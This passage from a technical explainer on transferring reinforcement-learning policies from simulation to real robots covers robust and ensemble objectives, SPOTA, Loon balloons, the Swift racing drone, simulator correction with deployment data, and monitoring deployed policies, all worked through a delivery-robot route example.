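The best-known algorithm of this kind is EPOpt (Ensemble Policy Optimization), which Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues introduced in 2016. It simulates runs with many different parameter values and updates the policy using only the fraction $\varepsilon$ with the lowest returns. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ it discards four runs out of five, so it needs five times as much simulation for the same amount of training data.

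Sorting single runs is also more cautious than the formula, because a run can go badly through bad luck as well as bad parameters. Over the range above, about 12% of ledge runs end in a slip, and all of these fall in the worst fifth. The worst fifth of runs averages about −32, while runs at the worst fifth of slip rates average 47.5. An engineer who wants protection only against wrong parameters should average several runs from each simulator before sorting.

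Muratore and colleagues trained policies with EPOpt at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ for two balancing machines. In simulation, these policies had somewhat lower returns at the expected parameter values but higher returns in difficult conditions such as low friction.

### The worst case

A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. The objective is to do as well as possible under the worst member of the set:

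$$\max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} V_{\pi,P}(s)$$

This is a game between the agent and an imaginary adversary who chooses the probabilities. Foffano (2022), in *REAL Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the problem becomes much easier if the adversary can choose separately for every state and action, a condition called (s,a)-rectangularity. The best policy then follows from repeated use of

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

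On the ledge, the calculation starts at the last step, which is worth 97 at the lowest slip rate, 0.005, and 94 at the highest, 0.02. The adversary chooses 0.02, so the value is 94. One step earlier, the value is $-2 - 0.02 \times 100 + 0.98 \times 94 = 88.1$. Repeating this for all ten steps gives a value of 45.1 at the start of the ledge. This is below 50, so the robust policy takes the safe route.

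| Slip rates in training | Ledge, average | Ledge, worst case | Route from averaging | Route from worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.05 | 32.7 | 3.7 | safe | safe |
| 0.005 and 0.02 | 57.9 | 45.1 | ledge | safe |
| 0.005 and 0.015 | 62.0 | 53.2 | ledge | ledge |

In the middle row, the robust policy earns 11.8 less per run than the ledge route if the true rate is 0.01, and 46.3 more if it is 0.05. The range in that row does not include 0.05, so the robot benefits at that rate only because slipping happens not to affect the safe route. In the bottom row, the ledge is also the better route in the worst case, so the robot takes it and would earn 3.7 at a true rate of 0.05.

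If the real environment belongs to the uncertainty set, the policy's true return cannot be lower than its worst-case return. Using the worst-case return as a forecast therefore avoids upward bias, but the forecast is usually too low.

Rectangular sets can lower the forecast further by including combinations of conditions that never occur. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. The wind adds five steps one way and saves five the other, so the total is the same whichever way it blows. A rectangular set lets an adversary choose the wind separately for every state, so the drone can face a headwind in both directions, which adds ten steps and lowers the forecast by 20.

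Foffano also describes a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, under which the adversary sees the state but not the action. The best policy may then have to choose actions at random. Suppose a storm has closed one of two bridges and the robot doesn't know which. If it always takes the same bridge, the worst case is that it never gets across. If it flips a coin, it gets across half the time whichever bridge is closed.

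When a problem is too large to solve exactly, engineers can train the adversary too. Foffano's method fits three neural networks to the data as alternative models of the environment. One policy learns to earn reward, while a second learns to choose, at each step, the network that will most reduce the first policy's reward. A setting controls how often the adversary chooses a network at random instead, so the method can range from an ordinary ensemble to a full worst case. In Foffano's tests on three small standard problems, training against the adversary gave better performance than treating the learned model as correct. This is encouraging, but three networks are most likely to include a close match to the real environment when the problem is small.

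### How wide to make the range

All three objectives depend on the range, and engineers often set it largely by judgement. Muratore and colleagues varied 21 parameters of a machine that balances a ball on a tilting plate. They gave the plate's length a standard deviation of 20%, although it is easy to measure. Gravity had the same relative spread, so about one simulator in twenty had gravity below 6.0 or above 13.7 metres per second squared. For friction between ball and plate, which is much harder to measure, the highest value was 40 times the lowest. The policies still worked on the real machine, but without a comparison against narrower ranges, one can't tell how much the wide ranges reduced performance.

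In the route example, suppose the true slip rate is 0.01, so the ledge is the better route, and the engineer trains on rates spread evenly between zero and some upper limit. If the objective is average performance over those rates, the robot abandons the ledge once the upper limit passes about 0.035. This threshold drops to about 0.019 if the objective considers only the worst fifth of slip rates, and to 0.017 if it considers only the worst case. Once the robot abandons the ledge, it loses 11.8 on every run. The more cautious the objective, the more carefully the engineer has to set the upper limit, because a single implausible value can decide the result.

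In an extreme case, the agent may learn nothing useful. Muratore and colleagues discuss methods in which a second agent disturbs the first during training, and warn that the second agent can make the task impossible if its disturbances have no limit. Too wide a range of friction or delay could have the same effect, because no policy can balance a ball if every command arrives too late.

A better starting point is to base each range on how well the engineer knows the parameter. Muratore and colleagues suggest measuring the parameters on the real machine and setting the spread from the uncertainty of those measurements. The delivery robot's test steps give a range of 0.02 to 0.08, and with that range every objective leads to the safe route.

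The engineer can also spend less effort on parameters that hardly matter. When Muratore and colleagues varied one parameter at a time in simulation, all their policies were equally insensitive to the radius of a small gear on the motor. Narrowing the range for such a parameter is unlikely to help much, but narrowing it for friction might.

### SPOTA and when to stop adding simulators

An engineer also has to decide how many simulators to draw from the chosen range. With too few, the policy overfits the sample and the forecast of its performance is too optimistic, an error called simulation optimisation bias. Muratore and colleagues proposed a stopping rule in 2018 and refined it in 2019. Their algorithm, SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), keeps drawing simulators until a policy is demonstrably close to the best one available for the whole distribution.

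SPOTA measures the *optimality gap* of a candidate policy $\pi_c$,

$$G(\pi_c) = \max_\pi J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_c)$$

where $J_{\text{sim}}$ is the average return over the full distribution of simulators. Nobody can calculate the first term, because it would require the best policy for infinitely many simulators. SPOTA estimates the gap in these steps:

1. It draws 5 simulators and trains the candidate policy on them.
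2. It draws a fresh simulator and trains the candidate further on it to produce a *reference policy*. It repeats this to get 20 reference policies.
3. It runs the candidate and each reference policy on that reference's own simulator, with the same starting positions and random noise for both, and records how much more the reference earns.
4. Where a reference earns less than the candidate, SPOTA looks for another reference policy that does better there. If it finds none that beats the candidate, it records a gap of zero.
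5. It calculates an upper limit on the average gap. If the limit is below a threshold set by the engineer, training stops. Otherwise SPOTA starts again with 10 simulators for the candidate and 2 for each reference, then 15 and 3, and so on.

Each reference policy has an advantage because it trained on the simulators used in the comparison. On average, the measured gap is therefore larger than the true gap, which makes the test conservative.

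This can be checked on the ledge with changing weather, where dry and wet days are equally common. Suppose SPOTA draws 20 single days, ten dry and ten wet, and the candidate always takes the safe route. On each dry day the reference policy learns to take the ledge and earns 11.8 more than the candidate, while on wet days it earns the same. The average measured gap is 5.9, although the true gap is zero because the safe route is the best single choice. If the candidate instead always takes the ledge, the reference policies earn 85.7 more on wet days and the same on dry days, so the measured gap is 42.9 and the true gap is 37.0. In both cases the measured gap exceeds the true gap by 5.9, which equals the simulation optimisation bias for one simulated day.

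The upper limit comes from the *bootstrap*, which estimates how much an average could vary by resampling the data. SPOTA draws 1,000 new sets from the recorded gaps, allowing repeats, and averages each one. If $\bar G$ is the original average and $Q_{0.05}$ the value that 5% of the new averages fall below, the limit is

$$\bar G^{U} = 2\bar G - Q_{0.05}$$

For the weather example, this gives about 8 for the safe route and 59 for the ledge. With a threshold of 10, SPOTA would accept the safe-route policy but continue training after the ledge policy.

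The limit has an approximate confidence level of 95%, but its accuracy depends on the quality of the reference policies. If the learning algorithm is weak, the references barely improve on the candidate, and a poor policy appears close to the best. Muratore and colleagues consider this the method's main limitation. SPOTA also repeats the test every round until a candidate passes, so a poor candidate has several chances to pass by luck, and the real confidence is probably below 95%. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each round trains 21 policies and uses only a fifth of the simulators to train the candidate.

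### Two real balancing machines

Muratore and colleagues then used the ball balancer and a cart that balances a pole to test SPOTA, EPOpt and a policy trained only with the manufacturer's parameter values. They ran each policy for 40 four-second trials with the ball and 10 eight-second trials with the pole, without adjusting it after simulation.

Policies trained at one set of parameter values failed in all but 2 of the ball trials and in every pole trial, although they had solved both tasks in simulation. Policies trained with SPOTA and EPOpt succeeded in most trials. All the policies had trained with noisy sensor readings, so sensor noise alone was not enough, and varying the physical parameters more likely explains the difference. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer's friction value for the ball balancer was wrong.

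These trials are good evidence for randomising parameters, but they are not much help in judging SPOTA's stopping rule, because EPOpt has no such rule and also transferred. A direct test would compare, on the real machine, policies that passed the rule with policies that failed it.

### Policies that adapt

Each objective so far produces one policy that does not adapt to the current environment. A policy with memory can do better by using recent observations. For example, if the last few braking commands took longer than usual to slow the robot, the floor is probably slippery, and the robot can drive more slowly from then on.

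Engineers build policies with memory in two main ways. One is to train a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, over randomised simulators and let it learn what to remember. The other is to train one network to estimate the parameters from recent experience and a second to choose actions given the estimate. The training objective can remain the average return. The best policy with memory does at least as well on that average as the best policy without it, since it can ignore what it remembers. Muratore and colleagues mention a recurrent policy among the earlier methods that transferred from simulation to a real robot without real training data.

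Whether adapting is better than caution depends on how much reward the robot gives up to get the information and how long the information stays useful. Suppose the ledge's slip rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.05 and never changes. Always taking the safe route earns 50 per run. A robot that knew the rate would average 55.9, so learning it can add at most 5.9 per run.

But the robot can learn the slip rate only by crossing the ledge. Suppose it tries the ledge for up to five runs, switches permanently to the safe route if it slips, and otherwise stays on the ledge. Over the test period, it loses an average of 29 in total compared with taking the safe route throughout. It then gains an average of 1.8 per run, because it has usually identified a good ledge or abandoned a bad one. These gains offset the initial loss after about 21 runs in total, and over 100 runs the robot gains about 1.4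 per run. If the slip rate changes every morning and the robot makes ten runs a day, testing loses about 2 per run, so the cautious policy is better.

The result would change if the robot could measure its grip on level ground near the ledge, because it would avoid nearly all of the reward lost to the test. The estimate of the slip rate also has to be accurate in deployment. A network trained only on slip rates between 0.005 and 0.02 may output 0.02, or any other value, when the true rate is 0.05.

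### The Loon balloons

High-altitude balloons are well suited to adaptation because they measure the wind around them as they fly. Loon, a sister company of Google that closed in 2021, used balloons to provide internet access from the stratosphere. Each balloon had to stay within 50 kilometres of a ground station, and it could steer only by rising or sinking into winds that blew in a useful direction. It could measure the wind only where it was and relied on forecasts for everywhere else.

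Loon and Google used reinforcement learning to train a controller for this task and published the results in *Nature* in 2020. According to *How to Drive a Balloon*, they modified historical weather data to produce many wind scenarios and simulated the balloon's physics in each. The reward was highest within 50 kilometres of the station and halved with every further 100 kilometres. Osprey, in *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, explains that the wind data were sparse, so the team added random noise to represent the range of plausible winds. This is domain randomisation with an entire wind field as the uncertain parameter.

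The public simulator that Greaves and Castro (2022), in *The Balloon Learning Environment*, describe has a similar structure. A neural network trained on past weather generates a forecast $W_0$, and the simulator adds noise $b$ to produce the wind $W$ that moves the balloon:

$$W = W_0 + b$$

The forecast, the true wind and the noise that separates them all vary with place, height and time. The agent receives the forecast, and the true wind at its present height, but not the noise elsewhere. It also receives an estimate of how uncertain each wind is. An agent trained this way can learn how far to trust a forecast, and to move up or down partly to measure the wind there.

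*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) reports that Loon's controller trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. In July 2019 the team used it to fly a balloon over Peru, while StationSeeker, the company's hand-designed controller, steered a second balloon nearby. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. This was a useful first check, but a single pair of balloons in slightly different winds can't establish which controller is better.

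A later version of the learned controller flew balloons over the Pacific for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, with an average of about three in the air at once. It kept them in range more often than StationSeeker and used less power. According to Candido, StationSeeker steered balloons quickly towards the centre, often overshot and had to bring them back. The learned controller let them drift within the permitted area, which saved power for returning from farther away when needed.

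According to AI Business, the *Nature* paper found that the learned controller stayed within range 55.1% of the time and StationSeeker 40.5%, a difference of 3.5 hours a day. The article doesn't specify whether these figures come from simulation or flight. *How to Drive a Balloon* reports that the learned controller stayed on target 7% more often in real-world tests. Neither comparison tests the same controller in matched simulated and real winds, so neither measures the sim-to-real gap.

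The Pacific test also took place in favourable conditions. Candido notes that StationSeeker was already known to perform very well there. This made it a demanding comparison, but the same winds helped the new controller. Osprey explains that station-keeping needs winds that blow in different directions at different heights, and that such winds are less reliable away from the equator. Disturbances from higher latitudes probably also made the task easier during the test. The learned controller might therefore do worse elsewhere, however much noise it had trained with, because at some places and times no available height has a wind that leads back to the station.

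Training over many winds may also be unnecessary if the balloon can plan during the flight. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that uses the forecast to search for a good sequence of movements, carries out the first few, and then plans again from the balloon's new position. Some versions also use recent wind measurements to correct the forecast near the balloon. Replanning limits the damage from a wrong forecast because the balloon follows each plan for only a short time.

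The planner needed no training but much more computation during the flight than Loon's learned controller. In the public simulator, it stayed in range up to 24% longer, or 1.8 hours more per day. These figures imply that the learned controller was in range about 31% of the time, far below the 55.1% that AI Business quotes. The two sets of winds differ, which may explain the gap and makes a score in one simulator a poor guide to performance in another. The planner's result comes from simulated forecast errors that follow the formula above, and Pasetsky and colleagues have yet to show that the planner would keep its lead in real winds.

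## Correcting the model and the policy with deployment data

Once a robot is deployed, every run produces data from the environment that its engineer previously had to guess at. The engineer can use these data to correct the simulator and retrain the policy in it, or let the policy keep learning on the robot itself. Either way, someone has to keep checking the robot's actual returns against the forecast.

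### Measuring the slip rate

*System identification* means estimating environment parameters from measurements of the real system. The usual method chooses the values that make the recorded transitions most probable:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log P_\theta(s' \mid s,a)$$

Suppose the engineer adds 100 steps on the ledge to the 200 in the inventory, and the robot slips 5 more times. A slip rate of $p$ gives these data a probability proportional to $p^{15}(1-p)^{285}$, which is highest at $p = 15/300 = 0.05$. The 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.08. The ledge's return is 30 at the lower end and −27 at the upper end, so the safe route has the higher return throughout the interval. The ledge would be the better choice only if the slip rate were below 0.017.

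Collecting 300 steps takes about 37 runs, and averaging the returns of those runs would give an interval about as wide. But the engineer can put the slip rate into the simulator and forecast the return of routes that the robot has never driven, such as one that crosses half the ledge. In total, the 37 runs earn about 1,700 fewer units of return than the same number of runs on the safe route would.

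A robot that always takes the safe route never collects these data, so a model that estimates each route separately keeps its old value for the ledge. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) calls this *lock-in* and gives an example in which the loss grows with the square of time. Suppose the ledge dries out slowly, and its return keeps rising by 0.1 a day after it overtakes that of the safe route. A robot that makes one run a day on the safe route will have lost a total of about 500 units 100 days after that point, and 2,000 after 200 days.

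If nothing has changed, trying the ledge only lowers the robot's return. Parikh and colleagues prove that the chance of detecting a hidden change, minus the chance of a false alarm, is at most the chance of trying the untested action at least once. To detect 80% of changes with a 5% false alarm rate, the robot must therefore have at least a 75% chance of trying the ledge. If the slip rate is still 0.05, this loses at least 35 units on average. A useful test would lose far more because one run gives little evidence about the slip rate.

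The engineer can sometimes avoid this loss by modelling what the two routes have in common. If rain makes both the yard and the ledge slippery, wheel slip on the safe route is evidence about the ledge. In a simulated fleet of vending machines, Parikh and colleagues found that this kind of inference did best when stocking mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at only a few machines. When demand had shifted at many, randomised tests on a sample of machines, within a fixed budget, did best in most scenarios. When mistakes were cheap, no method beat the original policy by more than a few percent.

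### Residual models and the Swift drone

Adjusting the slip rate cannot correct for an effect that the simulator leaves out. A *residual model* learns the difference between the simulator's predictions and what really happens, then adds it to later predictions. If a robot's stopping distance is 12 centimetres longer than predicted when it is empty and 20 centimetres longer when it is loaded, a residual model can learn both differences without anyone having to model how the brakes work.

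In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) used residual models for Swift, a drone that raced human champions around a 75-metre lap with seven gates. They trained a policy in simulation, then flew it on the real track for three runs, about 50 seconds in all. An external camera system tracked the drone's true position during these flights, so they could measure two kinds of error.

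One was in the drone's acceleration. The corrected simulator used

$$a = a_{\text{sim}}(s,c) + a_{\text{res}}(s,c)$$

where $s$ is the drone's state, $c$ is the commanded thrust and $a_{\text{res}}$ is the average error in the five most similar recorded situations. The other was in the drone's estimate of its own position, speed and orientation, which drifts in fast flight because the camera image blurs. This error varied from flight to flight, so they fitted a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, that generates many plausible patterns of drift. The policy then trained for another 20 million simulated steps with both corrections, after 100 million without them.

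In the races, Swift saw the track only through its own sensors. It won 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, and set the fastest time by half a second. Fifteen wins in 25 races are too few to show that it was better than the three pilots as a group, but they support the claim that it raced at their level. Four of its ten losses came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. Better flight data alone could not have prevented the collisions between drones, because the policy received no information about its opponent.

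Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift with three alternatives in simulation, including domain randomisation. With realistic errors in either the dynamics or the observations, none of the alternatives completed a lap. This comparison favours Swift, which had trained with the same residual model that generated the simulated observation errors. When the alternatives could use that model too, they completed more of the track, but only Swift finished reliably.

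A second round of data collection and fine-tuning changed the simulated lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, so the first 50 seconds of data had captured most of what this method could learn on that track. The method may not work on another track, because it always computes a correction from the five nearest records, even if they hardly resemble the current situation. Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that Swift can fail if the lighting changes.

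### Fitting a simulator to the values of policies

Most methods fit a simulator by reducing its average prediction error, which can leave large errors in places that matter. Suppose 1% of the steps in a log are on the ledge, and the model estimates the slip rate there as 0.01 instead of 0.05. This adds only 0.0008 to the average L1 error per step, but it makes the ledge's estimated return 58 too high.

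In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri propose minimising the largest value error over all policies:

$$\min_{\hat M}\,\max_\pi\,\left|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\right|$$

where $M$ is the real environment and $\hat M$ the simulator. Nobody can check every policy, so they train one to look for the simulator's mistakes. At each real step, its reward is the distance $W$ between the real and predicted distributions of the next state. Unlike the L1 distance, $W$ is only a centimetre if the prediction is a centimetre off. If values change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

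$$\max_\pi\left|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\right| \le \gamma L\,\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,W(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The algorithm repeatedly collects data where the error is large, estimates the error with a second network, and retrains the simulator.

The original objective ignores prediction errors that have no effect on value, such as those caused by a television showing static in the background. In the practical version, the error-seeking policy can earn reward by watching the television, because $W$ counts any difference between states. The method also doesn't limit what the policy does to find errors, which would be a concern on a real ledge.

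On five simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in sensitive regions, such as contact with the ground, by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. In the pendulum task, error in these regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, while average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, an expected trade-off. However, the standard model in this test learned only from the original data, which contained few sensitive situations, while the new method could collect more. The extra data may explain much of the gain.

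A second experiment gave both methods a million steps in the target environment, then trained a new policy entirely in each learned simulator. With the new method, the policies came close to the best possible return on all four tasks. The standard method, which collected data with a reward-seeking policy, failed on three. This is better evidence that a simulator needs data from where its predictions are wrong, although the target environments were also simulations. On a robot that makes 20 decisions per second, a million steps would take about 14 hours, not counting resets.

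### Tuning a simulator for real return

Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, drop prediction as the main objective. They choose the simulator parameters whose resulting policy earns the most in reality:

$$\max_\theta J_{\text{real}}(\pi_\theta) \quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi J_\theta(\pi)$$

An inner loop trains the policy in the simulator. An outer loop tries the policy in reality and adjusts the parameters. To know which way to adjust them, it needs the effect of a small parameter change on the trained policy. If $\phi$ stands for the policy's parameters and $g(\phi,\theta)$ for the training gradient, training has converged when $g = 0$, and differentiating this condition gives

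$$\frac{d\phi}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial\phi}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}$$

In one example, a simulated drone had to hold its position, and its simulator started with half the correct mass. The method's final mass estimate was still wrong but produced a nearly optimal policy. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the target system also narrowed the gap. The "real" drone was another copy of the simulator, and Anand and colleagues present the result as an illustration rather than a benchmark.

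A simulator tuned this way can be good for training but bad for forecasting. In the route example, every slip rate above 0.017 produces the safe route and a real return of 50, so the true rate of 0.05 scores no better than 0.02. At 0.02, the simulator would still estimate the ledge's return at 45 instead of 3.7. The objective is also flat on both sides of 0.017, so the outer loop has no gradient to follow unless the policy sometimes mixes the two routes. Anand and colleagues suggest choosing whichever of the equally good parameter values predicts best, and an engineer who also needs a forecast should do so.

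### Using a biased simulator to reduce noise

The engineer may have too little real data to train on it alone and a simulator too inaccurate to trust. Mixing the two sources gives an estimate between the ones they would give separately. If simulated runs get 80% of the weight, the ledge's estimated return is $0.8 \times 61.8 + 0.2 \times 3.7 \approx 50.2$, just high enough for the robot to take it. With the same weights, more data of both kinds would not change this.

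*Control variates* use the simulator only to reduce noise. Let $X$ be a noisy real measurement and $Y$ a simulated one whose average the engineer can find by running many simulations. The corrected measurement is

$$Z = X - \lambda\left(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y]\right)$$

A wrong simulator does not bias the result, because the bracketed term averages to zero. SureSim's correction of a finished policy's score has the same property. The best $\lambda$ reduces the variance by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $X$ and $Y$. A correlation of 0.8 reduces it by 64%, about as much as collecting 2.8 times as many real measurements would.

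Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, apply a correction of this kind each time the agent updates its value function, which they fit by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\delta_{\text{real}}^2 - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{sim}}^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\left[w\,\delta_{\text{sim}}^2\right]$$

Here $\delta_{\text{real}}$ is the gap between a value estimate and its target after a real step, and $\delta_{\text{sim}}$ is the same gap when the simulator supplies the next state. The weight $w$ corrects for differences in how often real and simulated runs visit each state and action. If $w$ is right, the simulated terms cancel on average, but they still offset some of the noise from which situations a small real log happens to contain. They don't offset the noise in what happened next, so the method would help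 little on the ledge, where nearly all the noise comes from whether the robot slips.

Hemo and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, using altered physics to represent the gap between simulation and reality. When they estimated the value of a fixed policy for a humanoid robot, control variates did better than real data alone at every amount of data. Plain mixing did better than control variates with very little real data, but worse after about 2,000 samples. When they trained policies for two walking robots, the methods performed similarly at small and medium gaps. At the largest gap, control variates were clearly best on one robot and tied for best on the other with a method that discards misleading simulated steps.

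The calculation requires a simulated step from each recorded real state, so the engineer must set the simulator to that state. If the robot senses its surroundings only through a camera, the engineer would need to estimate the full state separately. The engineer also has to estimate $w$, and errors in that estimate can reintroduce some of the bias.

### Learning on the robot

A policy can also keep learning after it leaves the simulator. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala et al., 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three real robots: an arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged robot that follows joystick commands and a remote-controlled race car that has to park. All three policies did worse on the real robots than in simulation. The car, for example, often overshot its parking place.

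The study used Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that trains two networks together. The *critic* estimates the value of each action, and the *actor* (the policy) learns to prefer actions the critic values highly. After the move to a real robot, some of the critic's estimates are too high because it learned them under different physics. The actor shifts towards the overvalued actions and reaches less familiar states, where the critic is even less accurate, a process As and colleagues call a "downward spiral". In a simulated version of the car with a mild mismatch, they compared the critic's estimates with the returns that followed. Overestimates became widespread as performance collapsed.

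Their analysis shows why the order of updates matters. Let $e$ be the critic's error and $q$ the fraction that remains after one critic update. If the actor waits for $M$ critic updates, the error distorts its next update by an amount proportional to

$$\beta\,q^M e$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the actor's steps. If $q = 0.9$, for instance, 90% of the error remains after one critic update but only 12% after 20. On the robots, As and colleagues updated the actor once for every 20 critic updates and reduced its step size. All three robots then improved. With equally frequent updates and a shared step size, none did. Because the comparison changed both settings at once, it does not show how much each contributed.

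The choice of early training data mattered too. One remedy is to mix the old simulated data with real data, then gradually phase out the simulated data so that its bias doesn't remain. Another is to run the unchanged policy for a while before learning starts. Five such runs were enough for the car and the four-legged robot, which both lost performance without them. The arm learned well either way, and after about ten minutes of training it grasped the cube almost every time. People still had to reset the robots between runs, and most results rest on three repetitions, so the study is better evidence of what causes a collapse than of how often one would occur.

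### Comparing forecasts with returns

Whichever method produced the policy, the operator should record a forecast before deployment and compare it with the robot's actual results. Suppose the robot takes the ledge with a forecast slip rate of 0.01 per step. About 9.6% of runs should end in a slip. Four or more slips in ten runs would happen about 1% of the time if the forecast were right, but 62% of the time if the slip rate were 0.05.

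If the operator repeats this check after every ten runs, the chance of at least one false alarm over 1,000 runs is about two in three. A *cumulative sum* test handles repeated checks better. The operator keeps a score that starts at zero and never falls below it. Each slip adds $\ln(0.401/0.096) \approx 1.43$, and each safe run subtracts 0.41. Each change is the logarithm of the outcome's probability at a slip rate of 0.05 divided by its probability at 0.01. With an alarm at a score of 7, false alarms come at least 1,100 runs apart on average, while a rise to 0.05 sets off the alarm after about 20 runs.

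An alarm can have different causes. A wet week can produce many slips even if the forecasts for wet and dry days are both correct, so the operator should score wet and dry days separately. If slips were more frequent than forecast from the first day, the simulator was wrong from the start, and every run is useful for refitting it. If they became more frequent later, the engineer should refit it mainly to the recent runs.

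The robot should often switch to the safe route before the operator is sure that the ledge is bad. Leaving a good ledge loses 11.8 per run, while staying on a bad one loses 46.3, so the safe route is better once the probability of a bad ledge exceeds $11.8/(11.8+46.3)$, or about 20%. Retraining can wait until there are enough data to refit the simulator, and the new policy then needs its own matched trials. The rules should also set a date for testing the ledge again, so that the robot does not stay on the safe route indefinitely.

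### Whether a deployed policy should keep changing

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that a deployed agent should keep learning if it still receives a reliable reward signal and its environment is too complex to master beforehand. It names four sources of change: the agent's own effects on its surroundings, outside events such as seasons and wear, new goals, and situations that never arose in training. A fixed policy gets worse under these changes until somebody notices and retrains it, whereas an agent that keeps learning can adjust as they happen.

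Behdin and colleagues give the example of Lyft, the ride-hailing company, which in 2021 introduced a system that learns from each match between driver and passenger. It brought in more than \$30 million in extra revenue a year. Another example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect new data and update the model every 1.5 to 2 hours. Behdin and colleagues credit the system as a whole with 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. These are good conditions for continual learning because feedback is plentiful and a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds of a programmer's time, while a slip on a ledge is much more serious. Cursor's method is also close to very frequent retraining, which Behdin and colleagues accept can count as continual learning if the system itself decides when to retrain.

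One argument against updating a policy after deployment is that each update produces a policy nobody has tested, whereas engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly beforehand. If a robot completes 300 trials without an accident, its accident rate is probably below 1%. That result applies only to the policy used in the trials, so a robot that updates every two hours would need another 300 trials after each update. Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies also become unsafe as the world changes, and they recommend constant monitoring with a fallback policy ready. They are right that old test results become unreliable, but this is a reason to repeat the tests and doesn't show that the updated policy is safe.

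They acknowledge that their argument also depends on a trustworthy reward. If the delivery robot's detector misses children, the reward won't reflect close passes to them, and further learning could make the robot's driving worse while its recorded return rises.

The engineer could let the delivery robot keep updating its estimate of the slip rate and use that estimate to choose between the two routes, while leaving the networks that drive each route as they were in the trials. The earlier driving tests would still apply as long as conditions on each route had not changed, and the engineer would only need to test the rule for choosing a route.
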